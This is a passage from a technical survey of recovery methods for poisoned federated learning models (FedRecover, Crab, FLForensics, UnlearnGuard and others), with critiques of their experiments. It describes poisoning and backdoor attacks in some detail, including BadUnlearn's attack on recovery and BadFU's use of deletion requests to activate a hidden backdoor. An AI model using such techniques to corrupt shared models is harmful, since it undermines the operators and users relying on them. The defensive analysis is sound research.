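FedEraser also applies the first round's stored updates directly, but the clients could repeat that round instead. To choose its restart point, Crab needs saved global models and some comparisons between updates, which together take much less space than the updates themselves.

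FedRecover can't use this shortcut, because it adds its correction to the whole stored update. Compression might help instead. Lang, Helvits and Shlezinger (2025), in *Memory-Efficient Distributed Unlearning*, propose a scheme called MEDU that shrinks the history in three steps:

1. In each round, the server keeps updates from a random subset of clients.
2. It divides each update into short pieces and drops any piece that has barely changed since the last time it stored that client's update.
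3. It rounds the remaining pieces to a limited set of values. Before rounding, it adds random noise that it can later subtract, so that the rounding errors tend to average out.

Attackers can't influence a random choice of clients, which is an advantage over Crab's selection rule. Lang and colleagues report that MEDU can cut storage 32-fold while still removing a backdoor. However, that figure is relative to a history stored at eight bytes per value. Neural networks usually train with four, so the practical saving is closer to 16-fold.

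MEDU recovers the model by replaying the remaining clients' updates without correcting them. The experiments removed one of 25 clients after 30 rounds of training. Even without compression, replay reduced accuracy by about 11% on MNIST and more than 20% on CIFAR-10. Compression caused little further loss, and on CIFAR-10 it sometimes improved accuracy.

Lang and colleagues then added ordinary training with only five clients. With the CIFAR-10 history compressed to 2% of its original size, accuracy was 49.2% after one round of this training and 67.0% after ten, compared with 69.5% for retraining, so much of the recovery came from the added rounds.

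FedRecover may not tolerate this much compression, because compression errors, like sampling noise, could badly distort its curvature estimates when the original and recovering models are close.

### Why less client work can take longer

Jiang and colleagues timed each recovery round in their test of Crab. FedRecover was the slowest method on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Retraining | FedEraser | FedRecover | Crab |
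|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.47 s | 1.56 s | 2.67 s | 0.68 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.25 s | 5.51 s | 8.93 s | 4.68 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.14 s | 12.06 s | 15.14 s | 11.64 s |

FedRecover replaces client work with server work, and the server's work also takes time. Suppose an exact round takes $c$ seconds and an estimated round takes $s$ seconds. If $E$ of the $T$ rounds are exact, FedRecover is faster than retraining when

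$$Ec + (T-E)s < Tc$$

which simplifies to $s < c$. However few exact rounds there are, FedRecover saves time only if the server can estimate a round faster than the clients can compute one.

That wasn't the case in this test. If the 26 exact rounds took as long as retraining rounds, the 14 estimated rounds on MNIST took about 4.9 seconds each.

The calculation itself shouldn't be this slow. Cao and colleagues say one estimate takes on the order of $M^2 s$ operations, where $s$ is now the number of stored pairs. This seems far too high, because their algorithm never builds the full $M \times M$ Hessian and its work grows only in proportion to $M$. For the Purchase network, their formula gives about a trillion operations per estimate, while DeltaGrad's count of 13 operations per parameter gives about 9 million. Most of the time was probably spent on other tasks, such as loading stored updates,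 and a better implementation might be much faster.

Simulations also understate how long client work takes, because simulated clients run on fast hardware and the server never waits for a phone to connect. If a round with real phones took a minute and the server needed 5 seconds to estimate a round, retraining for 2,000 rounds would take 33 hours, and FedRecover would take about 6.

Crab's short rounds on MNIST may also be partly due to simulation. Crab uses fewer clients per round, which saves time if a single machine runs them one after another. Real clients work in parallel, so each round takes as long as its slowest client.

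Li and colleagues found that PDLRecover, their serverless version of FedRecover, took 33% less time on average than retraining after an attack. In one MNIST test, PDLRecover took 439 seconds and retraining took 679. Only about 81 of PDLRecover's 1,000 rounds were exact and the rest were estimated, so an estimated round still took about 60% as long as an exact one.

### Testing the fastest result

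The most striking head-to-head result comes from the FAUN experiments in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*. After an untargeted attack on MNIST, the results were as follows:

| Method | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 124 s | 96.3% |
| Crab | 376 s | 93.6% |
| Retraining | 406 s | 97.8% |
| FedEraser | 490 s | 95.3% |
| FedRecover | 790 s | 92.7% |

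Retraining was faster and more accurate than FedEraser and FedRecover, so on these figures an operator would have no reason to use either. Crab was only 30 seconds faster than retraining and about 4 points less accurate.

But FAUN ran for only a quarter as many rounds as the others reportedly did. Retraining took about 2 seconds per round, so 50 rounds would have taken about 102 seconds, less than FAUN took. Without an accuracy figure for such a run, the comparison can't show whether FAUN is more efficient than retraining.

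The paper's treatment of the other methods is also questionable. The comparison supposedly used their default settings, but with those settings, FedEraser should have needed about a quarter of retraining's time, again about 102 seconds. The paper also describes Crab as starting from scratch, although its main feature is restarting from a later model.

FedRecover's default schedule computes 42 of the 200 rounds exactly. The rest of its running time averages about 4.5 seconds for each of the 158 estimated rounds, more than twice as long as a retraining round.

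A fairer test would plot accuracy against elapsed time for every method, including retraining and continued training of the poisoned model by honest clients. It would tune each method's settings with equal effort and add a realistic delay to every exchange with a client, since that delay could change the ranking.

### What stored updates reveal

Stored updates also put clients' privacy at risk. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) explains that if a client takes one plain gradient step, a curious server can divide the update by the learning rate to get the client's exact gradient. The server can then look for training data that would produce that gradient.

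This exact relationship doesn't hold when clients take several local steps or use momentum. Stored updates therefore reveal the most in the single-step setting, which is also the setting that suits FedRecover best.

Cao and colleagues argue that the history adds no risk if an intruder controls the server before training begins, because the intruder can read each update as it arrives. They accept that it may add risk if the intruder breaks in afterwards. Without a history, that intruder would find only the global model.

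FedADP, the method by Jiang and colleagues that adds noise to client updates, controls the amount with a privacy budget $\varepsilon$. A larger budget means less noise. Within fixed limits, the server sets

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t\, e^{|\text{change in loss}|}$$

The exponent is never negative, so the privacy budget can only rise during training, which weakens each client's protection. The printed noise formula also multiplies by the maximum update length twice. If that length is 0.1, clients would add only a tenth of the noise that the privacy guarantee requires.

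FedEraser's calibration rule allows the server to store only the lengths of updates. This would protect clients without any noise, because a single length can't contain enough information to reconstruct an image.

Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr warn that the recovered model can also leak information, because participants who see the model before and after unlearning may be able to infer what the server removed. This matters if the detector flagged an honest client by mistake.

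### Recovery under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual one. Clients usually add random masks to their updates, and the masks cancel out in the sum. In the one-parameter example, the updates in round one are $-10$, $-10$ and $8$. With masks of $5$, $-3$ and $-2$, the server receives $-5$, $-13$ and $6$. These add up to $-12$, so the server gets the correct average of $-4$ but can't tell that one client's update was very different from the others.

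This conflicts with nearly everything the server does after an attack. FedRecover, FedEraser, Crab, FedUP and FAUN all use individual updates or models. FLDetector does too, so the server may never get a list of suspects. The median and trimmed mean also need individual values, so the server loses their protection during training.

Retraining still works if the operator can identify the attackers in another way, for example by investigating hacked devices. FedEraser could probably work too if each client recorded the lengths of its own past updates. During recovery, the client would rescale its new update and send it through secure aggregation, so the server would not need to store any updates. But an undetected attacker could then choose any length for its update, whereas in ordinary FedEraser the server rescales the new update to the length of the stored one.

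*Federated Art Chase* points out that even with secure aggregation, the server can calculate the clients' pooled gradient from the change in the global model, provided each client takes a single plain gradient step.

Several recent methods combine unlearning with encryption, but they are designed for clients that want to leave:

- *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) uses homomorphic encryption, which allows the server to add and subtract numbers it can't read. A departing device uploads an encrypted record of its past contributions, and the server subtracts it.
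- *EFU* (2025) uses functional encryption, which allows the server to calculate only the aggregate. The server can't skip a client's unlearning update or distinguish it from an ordinary one, so it can't secretly ignore a request to forget.
- In *Federated Unlearning Made Practical*, the departing client can flip the sign of its update before sending it. The server then aggregates as usual, so the method should fit existing security systems.

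All three rely on the departing client to send the right information. The attacker in the one-parameter example could claim to have sent $-8$ instead of $8$, and subtracting that would double the damage.

PDLRecover doesn't need the attackers' help. Its clients hold past updates as shares, which only a large enough group can combine into an update. Each share is as large as the update, and for recovery to leave out the attackers, every client has to keep a separate share of every other client's updates. In Li and colleagues' MNIST experiment, with 200 clients, 1,000 rounds and a network of about 25 million parameters, that would be about 20 TB per client. The printed algorithm appears to keep only the sum of the shares, which takes far less space but makes it impossible to separate the attackers' part.

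PDLRecover also calculates L-BFGS estimates on the shares and then combines the results, which works only if the calculation is linear. For a model with more than one parameter, it generally isn't, because one term in the L-BFGS formula multiplies the difference between a client's updates by a ratio that depends on the same difference. The combined estimate will therefore generally be wrong. PDLRecover still reached 93.9% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 95.4% for retraining, so its experiments may have used a different calculation.

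The reported times can't include real network traffic either. In most exact rounds, each client would have to send about 20 GB of shares, yet the average round took less than half a second.

### Evidence from deployment

None of the studies that introduced FedEraser, FedRecover, Crab, FedUP, FAUN, PDLRecover and MEDU reports a recovery in a deployed system. Cao and colleagues mention the deployments at Google and WeBank but don't describe a recovery in either. Their HAR experiment is somewhat closer to practice because each client has data from a real person's phone, but the clients are simulated.

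A trial on real devices could measure things that simulations can't, such as how many clients respond when the server asks them to retrain. In the example with a million clients, full retraining would require each phone to download and upload 100 small models, about 216 MB in total. Many phones could manage that over a few weeks, so getting enough clients to take part may be harder than paying for the traffic.

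## What late or mistaken detection costs

Most of the comparisons so far start with a finished training run and a correct list of attackers. In practice, the list may arrive partway through training or months after deployment, and it may miss some attackers and include honest clients.

The most obvious harm from late detection is that people keep using the poisoned model. In the FLDetector experiment on CIFAR-10, the untargeted attack cut accuracy by 38 points, so a service running that model would make about 380 more mistakes per 1,000 predictions. A backdoor does harm only when the attacker uses the trigger, which may not happen until long after training.

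Each further round also adds a global model and a set of client updates to the stored history, and retraining has one more round to repeat. The poisoned model also follows a different path from the one it would have taken with honest clients. In the one-parameter example, the gap between the two paths is 3 after one round and 4.56 after four. It then narrows towards 4, because the clean model has almost stopped changing while the poisoned one is still rising slowly towards 6.

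So the gap needn't keep growing, although the errors from replaying old updates do.

Late detection matters least for methods that repair the poisoned model in place. FAUN, the method in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, stores the same amount of history however long training lasts. Recovery takes 50 rounds, which is more than retraining would need if detection came in round 40, but a fortieth of what retraining would need if detection came after 2,000 rounds.

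### When stored history starts to pay

FedRecover's default settings show how the value of stored history depends on the time of detection. With 20 warm-up rounds, five final ones and no abnormality fixing, detection in round 40 means

$$20 + 5 + \left\lfloor \frac{40-25}{10} \right\rfloor = 26$$

exact rounds, compared with 40 for retraining. The last column of the table assumes that the operator planned 2,000 rounds and still has to run the rest of them after recovery.

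| Round of detection | Exact rounds with FedRecover | Saving on recovery | Saving on all remaining client work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 26 | 35% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 32 | 68% | 3.4% |
| 500 | 72 | 86% | 21% |
| 2,000 | 222 | 89% | 89% |

If detection comes in round 40, FedRecover saves each client only 14 rounds, or 35%, and almost all of the training is still to come. Plain retraining is better at that point because it avoids estimation errors and requires hardly any more work. By round 500, FedRecover saves each client 428 rounds. If an exact round takes a minute and an estimated one takes five seconds, recovery then takes 1.8 hours instead of 8.3.

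FedRecover needs client updates from the start of training, so the operator has to decide whether to store them before knowing how quickly an attack will be detected. There is little reason to keep a full history if the detector is likely to catch attackers within the first hundred rounds, but a strong reason if the operator may learn of an attack only after deployment.

### How far back to restart

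Restarting from a later model also reduces the extra recovery work caused by late detection, as long as that model is clean enough. In the 40-round experiments by Jiang and colleagues, Crab restarted from between rounds 5 and 7 when there were few attackers, but from round 2 or 3 when half the clients were malicious. Rollback therefore skipped at most 7 rounds, and it skipped the fewest after the strongest attacks. Most of Crab's savings come from storing only 60% of the rounds.

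Accepting a more contaminated model would skip more rounds, but accuracy fell noticeably when Jiang and colleagues raised the limit on the attackers' influence to 90% of the honest clients' influence. Even the default 30% limit may be much less safe in a long training run, because Crab compares the influence each group has accumulated since the start of training.

Suppose the honest clients have an influence of 1 in every round, and the attackers, once they start, also have an influence of 1. After $c$ clean rounds and $k$ rounds of attack, the rule accepts the model if

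$$k \le 0.3\,(c+k)$$

The method accepts a model after up to 4 rounds of attack if there were 10 clean rounds, up to 42 if there were 100, and up to 428 if there were 1,000. The attack is equally strong in all three cases, and a single malicious update can be enough to plant a backdoor. Comparing influence over only the last few rounds would prevent additional clean rounds from raising this limit.

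A simpler approach is to go back a fixed number of rounds. *FedHAN* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system where the server aggregates the first $K$ updates to arrive instead of waiting for slow devices. After detection, the server goes back $m$ rounds and rebuilds the model using both exact and estimated updates, as in FedRecover.

With a fixed rollback of $m$ rounds, the number of exact rounds depends on $m$, not the length of training. For $m = 50$ and FedRecover's warm-up and correction period, it would be 23, whether detection came in round 100 or round 2,000. Storage also levels off at $mK$ client updates plus about four model-sized records per client. But the restart model is clean only if the attack began within the last $m$ rounds, so a fixed rollback needs a detector with a known maximum delay.

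### When the list misses attackers

Completely removing the flagged clients' influence doesn't guarantee a clean model. Suppose a second attacker joins the one-parameter example and also sends $+8$ in every round. The poisoned model then settles at 2. If the detector catches only one attacker, retraining removes that client's influence completely, but the new model settles at 6. It reaches 10 only if the detector catches both.

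Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover with up to half of the attackers missing from the list of detected clients. The missed attackers continued the untargeted attack whenever the server asked for real updates. FedRecover's test error rate was almost the same as that of retraining with the same list, except with FedAvg when the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers. FedRecover saved clients about the same amount of work however many attackers were missed.

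Cao and colleagues attribute this to the small number of exact rounds, since missed attackers can send new updates only in those. That explanation is incomplete because missed attackers also affect the other rounds. In those rounds, the server estimates each remaining client's update from the stored one, and a missed attacker's stored updates are malicious. In the one-parameter example, the missed attacker always sends 8, so a good estimate of its update is also 8, and FedRecover settles at 6, as retraining does.

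The aggregation rule probably provides more of the protection. If the detector misses 8 of 20 attackers, 88 clients remain, and the trimmed mean discards the 20 highest and 20 lowest values for each parameter. FedAvg discards nothing, and it was the only rule under which FedRecover and retraining diverged. These tests also can't rule out attackers who wait until recovery begins to attack.

### When the list includes honest clients

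FedRecover also performed about as well as retraining when the detector wrongly flagged up to half of the honest clients. But retraining excluded the same clients, so this result doesn't show that removing them was harmless.

The damage to the recovered model depends on which clients the server removes. In the usual simulation of non-IID MNIST data, each digit has a group of about ten clients that receives half of its images, and the other clients share the rest. Removing ten clients at random loses about a tenth of the images of every digit, while removing one digit's group loses half of the images of that digit. A hospital that treats a rare disease may hold nearly all of the examples, and without it the recovered model may not recognise the disease at all.

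Overall accuracy can hide a loss in a single class. If accuracy on one of ten digits falls by 20 points, the average falls by only 2. An operator should therefore compare the error rate for each class before and after recovery.

A detector can both miss attackers and flag honest clients, and removing the clients it flags may then increase the attackers' share. Jia and colleagues tested FLDetector against a CIFAR-10 backdoor attack by 20 of 100 clients. The attackers didn't enlarge their updates, which made them harder to detect. FLDetector missed 17 of them and flagged 43 honest clients. Removing all the flagged clients would leave 17 attackers and 37 honest clients, raising the attackers' share from 20% to 31%.

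Removing the flagged clients increases the attackers' share of the remaining clients whenever the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to more than 100%. The extreme case was ALIE, an attack that optimises malicious updates to avoid detection. Against ALIE, FLDetector flagged every honest client and none of the attackers on three image datasets.

The comparison of detectors in *FedHAN* is less clear. After a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, its table lists a false alarm rate of 78%, a miss rate of 17% and an overall accuracy of 75% for FLDetector. These figures are inconsistent, because with 10 attackers among 50 clients, the two error rates would give an accuracy of about 34%. Swapping the rates gives 71%, so the columns are probably reversed and FLDetector probably missed most of the attackers. The order matters much less for FedHAN's own detector, whose rates were 12% and 8%.

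### Tracing attackers after deployment

FLForensics starts with a mistake made by the finished model. Jia and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as the first method for tracing such a mistake back to malicious clients in federated learning. It works as follows:

1. During training, the server saves the global model and the clients' updates every ten rounds.
2. When someone finds an input $x$ to which the model gives the attacker's label $y$, the server calculates how much each client contributed to that answer:

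$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot g_t^i$$

3. The server repeats the calculation with the same label and an image of random noise, which gives a second score, $s_i'$.
4. It groups clients with similar pairs of scores and treats every group with a positive average $s_i$ as suspect.
5. It flags a suspect group if the ratio of its average $s_i'$ to its average $s_i$ is no higher than the ratio for all suspect groups together.

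Here $\ell$ is the model's loss, $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate and $g_t^i$ is the change that client $i$ made to the model, scaled to a length of 1. A positive score means the client's changes made the attacker's label more likely.

The second score protects honest clients that happen to have many examples of the label $y$. Their updates make $y$ more likely for almost any input, whereas an attacker's updates do so mainly for the attacker's chosen inputs. Suppose 20 attackers each have a first score of 10 and a second score of 1, and ten honest clients with many examples of $y$ each score 6 on both. The ratio of second to first scores across all suspects is $80/260 = 0.31$. The server flags the attackers, whose ratio is 0.1, and clears the honest clients, whose ratio is 1.

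Without the second score, FLForensics wrongly flagged exactly ten of the 80 honest clients in many of the tests. In the simulation, a group of about that size receives most of the examples of one label, so the flagged clients were probably the hardest to replace.

The full method was much more accurate. The table compares it with FLDetector on some of the tests. "Scaling" is a backdoor attack with a trigger, and "edge" is an attack that mislabels unusual inputs. Sentiment140 contains tweets, and ImageNet-Fruits contains photographs of fruit and vegetables.

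| Dataset and attack | Honest clients flagged by FLDetector | Attackers missed by FLDetector | Honest clients flagged by FLForensics | Attackers missed by FLForensics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, scaling | 3.8% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling | 53.8% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, edge | 80% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Sentiment140, scaling | 97.5% | 100% | 2.5% | 0% |
| ImageNet-Fruits, edge | 28.1% | 25% | 3.1% | 12.5% |

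FLForensics has an advantage in this comparison because it is given one input that the attack affects. Jia and colleagues also prove that attackers should have higher first scores than most honest clients. But their definition of an attack assumes that malicious updates reduce the loss on the attacker's input at least as much as honest ones do, so the proof adds little to the experimental evidence.

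Storage ranged from 3 GB to 22 GB. On CIFAR-10, the server saved 150 of 1,500 rounds, which took about 15 GB. With only ten saved rounds, it still found every attacker, though it wrongly flagged three honest clients. A server with little space could therefore probably save far fewer rounds.

### The limits of tracing

FLForensics needs to start from an input that is part of the attack. Its last step always flags at least one suspect group, because the ratio for all suspects is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, and at least one group must be at or below that average. If the operator starts with an ordinary misclassification, the server may flag honest clients as malicious.

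Jia and colleagues propose a check that compares the two scores within each suspect group. It correctly identified 96% of 50 attack inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary mistakes. But if attacks cause only 1% of all reported mistakes, about two thirds of the inputs it labels as attacks will be ordinary mistakes. The operator should trace several suspicious inputs and look for clients that appear on every resulting list of suspects.

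FLForensics doesn't work for untargeted attacks, where the wrong answers aren't tied to chosen inputs. It also becomes less reliable when attackers act only occasionally, and it missed 35% of attackers when each had a 20% chance of attacking in any round. Jia and colleagues argue that evading FLForensics makes an attack ineffective, but the backdoor in that test still worked on 20% of triggered inputs, which could be enough for fraud.

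Saving rounds on a fixed schedule gives attackers another opening. If they learned that the server saves every tenth round, they could behave honestly in those rounds and attack in the others, leaving no malicious updates in the history. Choosing the rounds at random and keeping the choice secret would make this much harder.

In the CIFAR-10 edge attack, FLForensics missed two of the 20 attackers. Retraining the model without the other 18 reduced the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6% and raised accuracy from 81.9% to 82.8%. Jia and colleagues don't give the success rate for a model trained without any attackers, so it is unclear how much of the 5.6% came from the two missed attackers.

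Jia and colleagues suggest FedRecover as an alternative to retraining that takes less computation. After 1,500 rounds of training, its default schedule would need clients to compute exact updates in only 172 rounds, 89% fewer than retraining. But FedRecover needs stored updates from every round, while FLForensics stores only a tenth of them. An operator who wanted to use both would need about 150 GB of storage for the CIFAR-10 experiment instead of 15 GB.

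### Recovering one window at a time

Building recovery into training keeps the delay short. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, a September 2026 preprint, the server divides training into windows of ten rounds. At the end of each window, it scores the clients using nearly the same test as FLDetector. If the scores fall into two clusters, the server excludes the clients with the higher scores and rebuilds the window.

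Recovery follows the same pattern as FedRecover on a smaller scale. Clients send real updates in the first two rounds, the last two, and every third round in between, and the server estimates the rest. The first window has no earlier model to refer to, so the server uses stored values from the same round.

This scheme needs six exact rounds in a ten-round window, whether the attack comes early or late. For an attack in round 500, retraining would take 500 exact rounds, FedRecover 72 and this scheme six. Returning to the start of the window and training normally would take ten. Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from detecting the attack quickly, and the estimates save only four more rounds.

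The experiments restored accuracy on MNIST to between 88% and 93%, with 5% to 45% of the clients malicious. The speed-up was much smaller than the abstract suggests. It promises at least a 20-fold reduction in computation, but the reported times show a reduction of less than fourfold:

| Malicious clients | Attack begins in round | Retraining | Window recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 | 3.05 min | 0.81 min |
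| 15% | 30 | 3.17 min | 0.83 min |
| 35% | 1 | 3.10 min | 2.49 min |
| 35% | 20 | 3.16 min | 1.64 min |
| 35% | 30 | 3.20 min | 0.84 min |

The recovery times are all close to one, two or three times 0.82 minutes, which suggests that the server rebuilt up to three windows. If retraining took 40 rounds, as the accuracy results suggest, ten ordinary rounds took about 0.8 minutes. Estimating updates would then have saved no time in this simulation.

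The scheme also depends on the detector catching the attackers in the window in which the attack starts. If it catches them one window later, the server rebuilds the model from a snapshot that is already poisoned.

### Frequent checks and false alarms

Checking more often shortens the delay, but it gives the detector more chances to flag honest clients. The preprint doesn't report how often this happens. Suppose each honest client has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any window. Because the scheme excludes a client after its first alarm, it would exclude 87% of honest clients over 2,000 rounds (200 windows). With a 0.1% chance, it would still exclude 18%.

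These figures assume that false alarms are independent. In practice, the same unusual clients will probably trigger them repeatedly, so the server would lose fewer clients but tend to lose those with the rarest data.

False alarms also create extra work for the other clients. If each of 100 honest clients had a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged in an early window, about 63% of those windows would contain a false alarm. Rebuilding each affected window takes six exact rounds, so client work would rise by about 38% even if nobody attacked.

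Averaging a client's score over a window of 40 rounds instead of ten roughly halves the random variation, but it lets an attack run up to four times as long. It also does not help an honest client whose data are always unusual.

Separating the decision to undo a round from the decision to exclude a client would help. The loss check in *Fast, Private, and Protected* lets the server undo a round without deciding who is responsible, using losses it already collects to choose which clients will train next. A false alarm therefore wastes a round but doesn't remove anyone's data.

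A server using windows could take a similar approach by suspending a suspected client, rebuilding the window without it and waiting for more evidence before making the exclusion permanent. FedTrident's rule of three detections in a row already does something like this. Waiting delays the permanent exclusion of real attackers, but they can't do further damage if the server ignores their updates while they are under suspicion.

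## Attacks on the recovery process

Most recovery methods need the remaining clients to train again, and some of those clients may be attackers. The detector may have missed them, or they may have behaved honestly throughout the original training. These dormant attackers can start sending malicious updates once recovery begins.

Recovery methods that need more client updates give attackers more chances to interfere. Retraining requires real updates in every round, and FedEraser requires them in every saved round. FedRecover's default schedule requires them in 222 of 2,000 rounds. FedUP and FAUN use ordinary training rounds to restore accuracy. Replay requires nothing from clients, but its models perform little better than guessing.

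Suppose a dormant attacker remains with the two honest clients in the one-parameter example and sends $+8$ whenever the server requests a real update during recovery. Retraining then settles at 6 instead of 10. FedRecover does better at first because its estimates for the dormant attacker come from honest stored updates. If the curvature estimates stay correct, each correction round moves the model from about 10 to 8.67, and the next nine estimated rounds bring it back. But the last five rounds, the final tuning that normally removes estimation errors, all use real updates and move the model from 10 to 6.53.

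FedRecover limits the size of its estimated updates but doesn't check the real updates that clients send. If an estimate exceeds the limit, the server asks the client for a replacement and accepts whatever it receives. The server also uses the reply to calculate that client's curvature, so a false reply can distort later estimates too.

### FedRecover's adaptive backdoor test

Cao and colleagues considered attackers who know that the server uses FedRecover. In their test, backdoor attackers that the detector had missed enlarged their updates to make up for the attackers the server had removed. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, the attack success rate stayed low and FedRecover still saved clients most of their work. The test error rate rose slightly as the detector missed more attackers.

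This test was fairly easy to pass. The trimmed mean discards extreme values, so attackers gain little by enlarging their updates. In Wang and colleagues' very similar setup, the backdoor hardly worked against the trimmed mean even before recovery. A test with FedAvg would have been more informative.

Cao and colleagues didn't design a new untargeted attack for recovery, arguing that the existing one is already optimal because it solves the same optimisation problem however many attackers remain. But that attack is designed to push the model as far off course as possible in each round, which isn't necessarily the best way to disrupt the whole recovery. They left attacks planned across training, detection and recovery for future work.

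### BadUnlearn

Wang and colleagues introduced BadUnlearn, an attack on the recovery process, in 2025. It is designed to make the recovered model resemble the poisoned one, so that recovery appears to finish normally but changes little.

The experiments used MNIST and 100 clients. Twenty clients poisoned the original training, and the server detected and removed them all. Of the 80 that remained, 20% then attacked during recovery. The table shows test error rates when the attackers in the original training used the untargeted attack by Fang and colleagues:

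| Aggregation rule | Poisoned model | FedRecover, no attack during recovery | FedRecover, same attack again | FedRecover, BadUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 23% | 5% | 6% | 24% |
| Median | 41% | 11% | 15% | 39% |
| Trimmed mean | 20% | 15% | 16% | 23% |

Repeating the original attack during recovery did little harm, as Cao and colleagues had found. The BadUnlearn attack brought the error rate back to about its level before recovery, so the older attack was not optimal.

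The backdoor result is more worrying. With FedAvg, the recovered model gave 98% of triggered images the attacker's label, while its error rate on ordinary images was 4%. An operator who checked accuracy only on ordinary images would have concluded that recovery had worked. With the median and trimmed mean, the backdoor succeeded on only 2% to 3% of triggered images, but the poisoned models had no working backdoor to restore.

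BadUnlearn did almost no harm when the original training had been clean. FedRecover's error rate was then 6% to 7%, as we would expect if the attack pulls the model towards the original one. However, the attack's effect doesn't always match its stated aim. FedRecover's error rate rose from 12% to 89% as the share of attackers during recovery rose from 5% to 50%. An 89% error rate is close to random guessing and far worse than that of any poisoned model in the table.

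The attackers didn't need much information. When they knew neither the honest clients' updates nor the server's aggregation rule, FedRecover's error rates were still 22% to 38%. More elaborate aggregation rules didn't solve the problem either:

| Aggregation rule | Poisoned model | FedRecover under BadUnlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Bulyan | 13% | 19% |
| Krum | 10% | 16% |
| FLAME | 6% | 21% |

In all three cases, the operator would have had a more accurate model by leaving the poisoned one alone.

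BadUnlearn also affected FATS, which aims for the same distribution of models as retraining, and TFUA, another unlearning method. Their error rates were 25% and 22%. FATS's guarantee covers only the influence of removed data, so it doesn't protect against attackers who remain. Wang and colleagues don't report error rates for these two methods without an attack during recovery, so it is unclear how much of the error BadUnlearn caused.

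The published results don't include retraining under BadUnlearn either. This gap is important because retraining might be at least as exposed, since attackers can take part in every round. If 20% of the remaining clients used the original attack, retraining would largely repeat the conditions that produced error rates of 20% to 41%.

The experiment also assumes a powerful attacker. One group of 20 clients poisons the model and is detected, while another 16 behave honestly for 2,000 rounds. If one attacker controls both groups, it controls 36 of the original 100 clients. Controlling that many would be hard among hospitals under contract but easier where anyone can register an account.

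There is some uncertainty about the attack because its printed objective compares the poisoned model's parameters with an aggregated update, which is a change in the parameters. The formula therefore doesn't explain the results. A test on a second dataset would also help.

### UnlearnGuard

The proposed defence, UnlearnGuard, works like FedRecover but accepts an estimated update only if it is similar enough to the client's recent stored updates. One version measures similarity by distance and the other by direction. If an estimate fails this check, the server requests an exact update from the client. The direction version also rescales accepted estimates to the median length of the recent updates.

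In the untargeted tests with BadUnlearn, the error rates were as follows. The retraining results come from a run without attackers.

| Aggregation rule | FedRecover | UnlearnGuard, distance | UnlearnGuard, direction | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 24% | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| Median | 39% | 14% | 9% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 23% | 14% | 6% | 6% |

Both versions also removed the backdoor, leaving it with a success rate of at most 1%. Against attackers who knew exactly how the checks worked, the direction version had error rates of 5% to 8% and the distance version 6% to 16%.

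UnlearnGuard's results are good, but it checks the server's estimates, not the clients' replies. Its protection probably comes mostly from requesting fewer replies. It starts with only five exact rounds and has no scheduled corrections or final tuning. After those rounds, the server contacts a client only if an estimate fails the check. Dormant attackers have honest stored updates, so the estimates for them are mostly honest too.

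By the same reasoning, UnlearnGuard would probably be less effective against attackers who poisoned the original training and escaped detection. Their stored updates are malicious, so a malicious estimate would fit their past behaviour and pass the check.

Wang and colleagues don't report how often UnlearnGuard contacted clients. The direction check as printed can't reject any estimate, so clients would take part in only five of the 2,000 rounds. Yet FedRecover became far less accurate on MNIST without periodic correction. Either rescaling makes the estimates much better, or the experiments used a different check and collected many more real updates. The algorithm also seems to let the server rescale clients' replies, which would limit the damage from a very large reply.

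UnlearnGuard's theorem doesn't show that the method is robust against BadUnlearn, although Wang and colleagues describe it as provably so. The theorem assumes that the server detected every attacker during the original training, which leaves nobody to carry out BadUnlearn. The proof relies on this assumption in the exact rounds, where it treats each client's reply as the true gradient of that client's loss.

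UnlearnGuard's theorem gives the same bound as FedRecover's and also requires strongly convex losses, so it doesn't cover the neural network in the experiments. The bound would hold even if the server accepted every estimate without checking it, so it can't explain why UnlearnGuard did better than FedRecover.

A more direct defence would be for the server to estimate every client's reply in each exact round and compare the estimate with the reply it receives. In the one-parameter example, when the model is at 10, the server would estimate 0 for the dormant attacker but receive 8. Clients would do no extra work. In a neural network, the estimates are less reliable, especially with small mini-batches or non-IID data, so the server should probably look for clients whose replies repeatedly differ from its estimates by much more than other clients' do.

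### Attacks through deletion requests

Many servers must also handle clients' requests to delete their data. Attackers can exploit these requests even if they have never been suspected.

In *BadFU*, a malicious client trains on data that plant a backdoor, together with other data that mask it. After training, the client asks the server to delete the masking data, and the backdoor becomes active. The experiments used five clients by default, one of them malicious, and the backdoor data made up less than 2% of the total. With FedAvg, the attack success rates included the following:

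| Dataset and network | Before deletion | After retraining | After FedEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 19.9% | 92.0% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.6% | 99.3% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 11.3% | 91.0% | 49.2% |

The attack worked best against retraining, the usual standard for judging removal methods, because retraining removed the masking data completely. SIFU's certified removal didn't prevent the attack either, and the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 14.7% to 85.6%.

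Robust aggregation made the backdoor harder to notice before deletion. With the median rule on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate rose from 6.6% before deletion to 96.3% afterwards, while ordinary accuracy changed little. Neural Cleanse, a tool that searches a finished model for likely triggers, didn't flag the backdoored class in the trained model, although it did flag a class in a clean one.

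An honest client's deletion request didn't activate the backdoor. The danger comes from letting a client choose which of its records to remove. After an attack, the server should therefore remove everything a flagged client contributed. In these experiments, that would have removed both the backdoor and the data that masked it.

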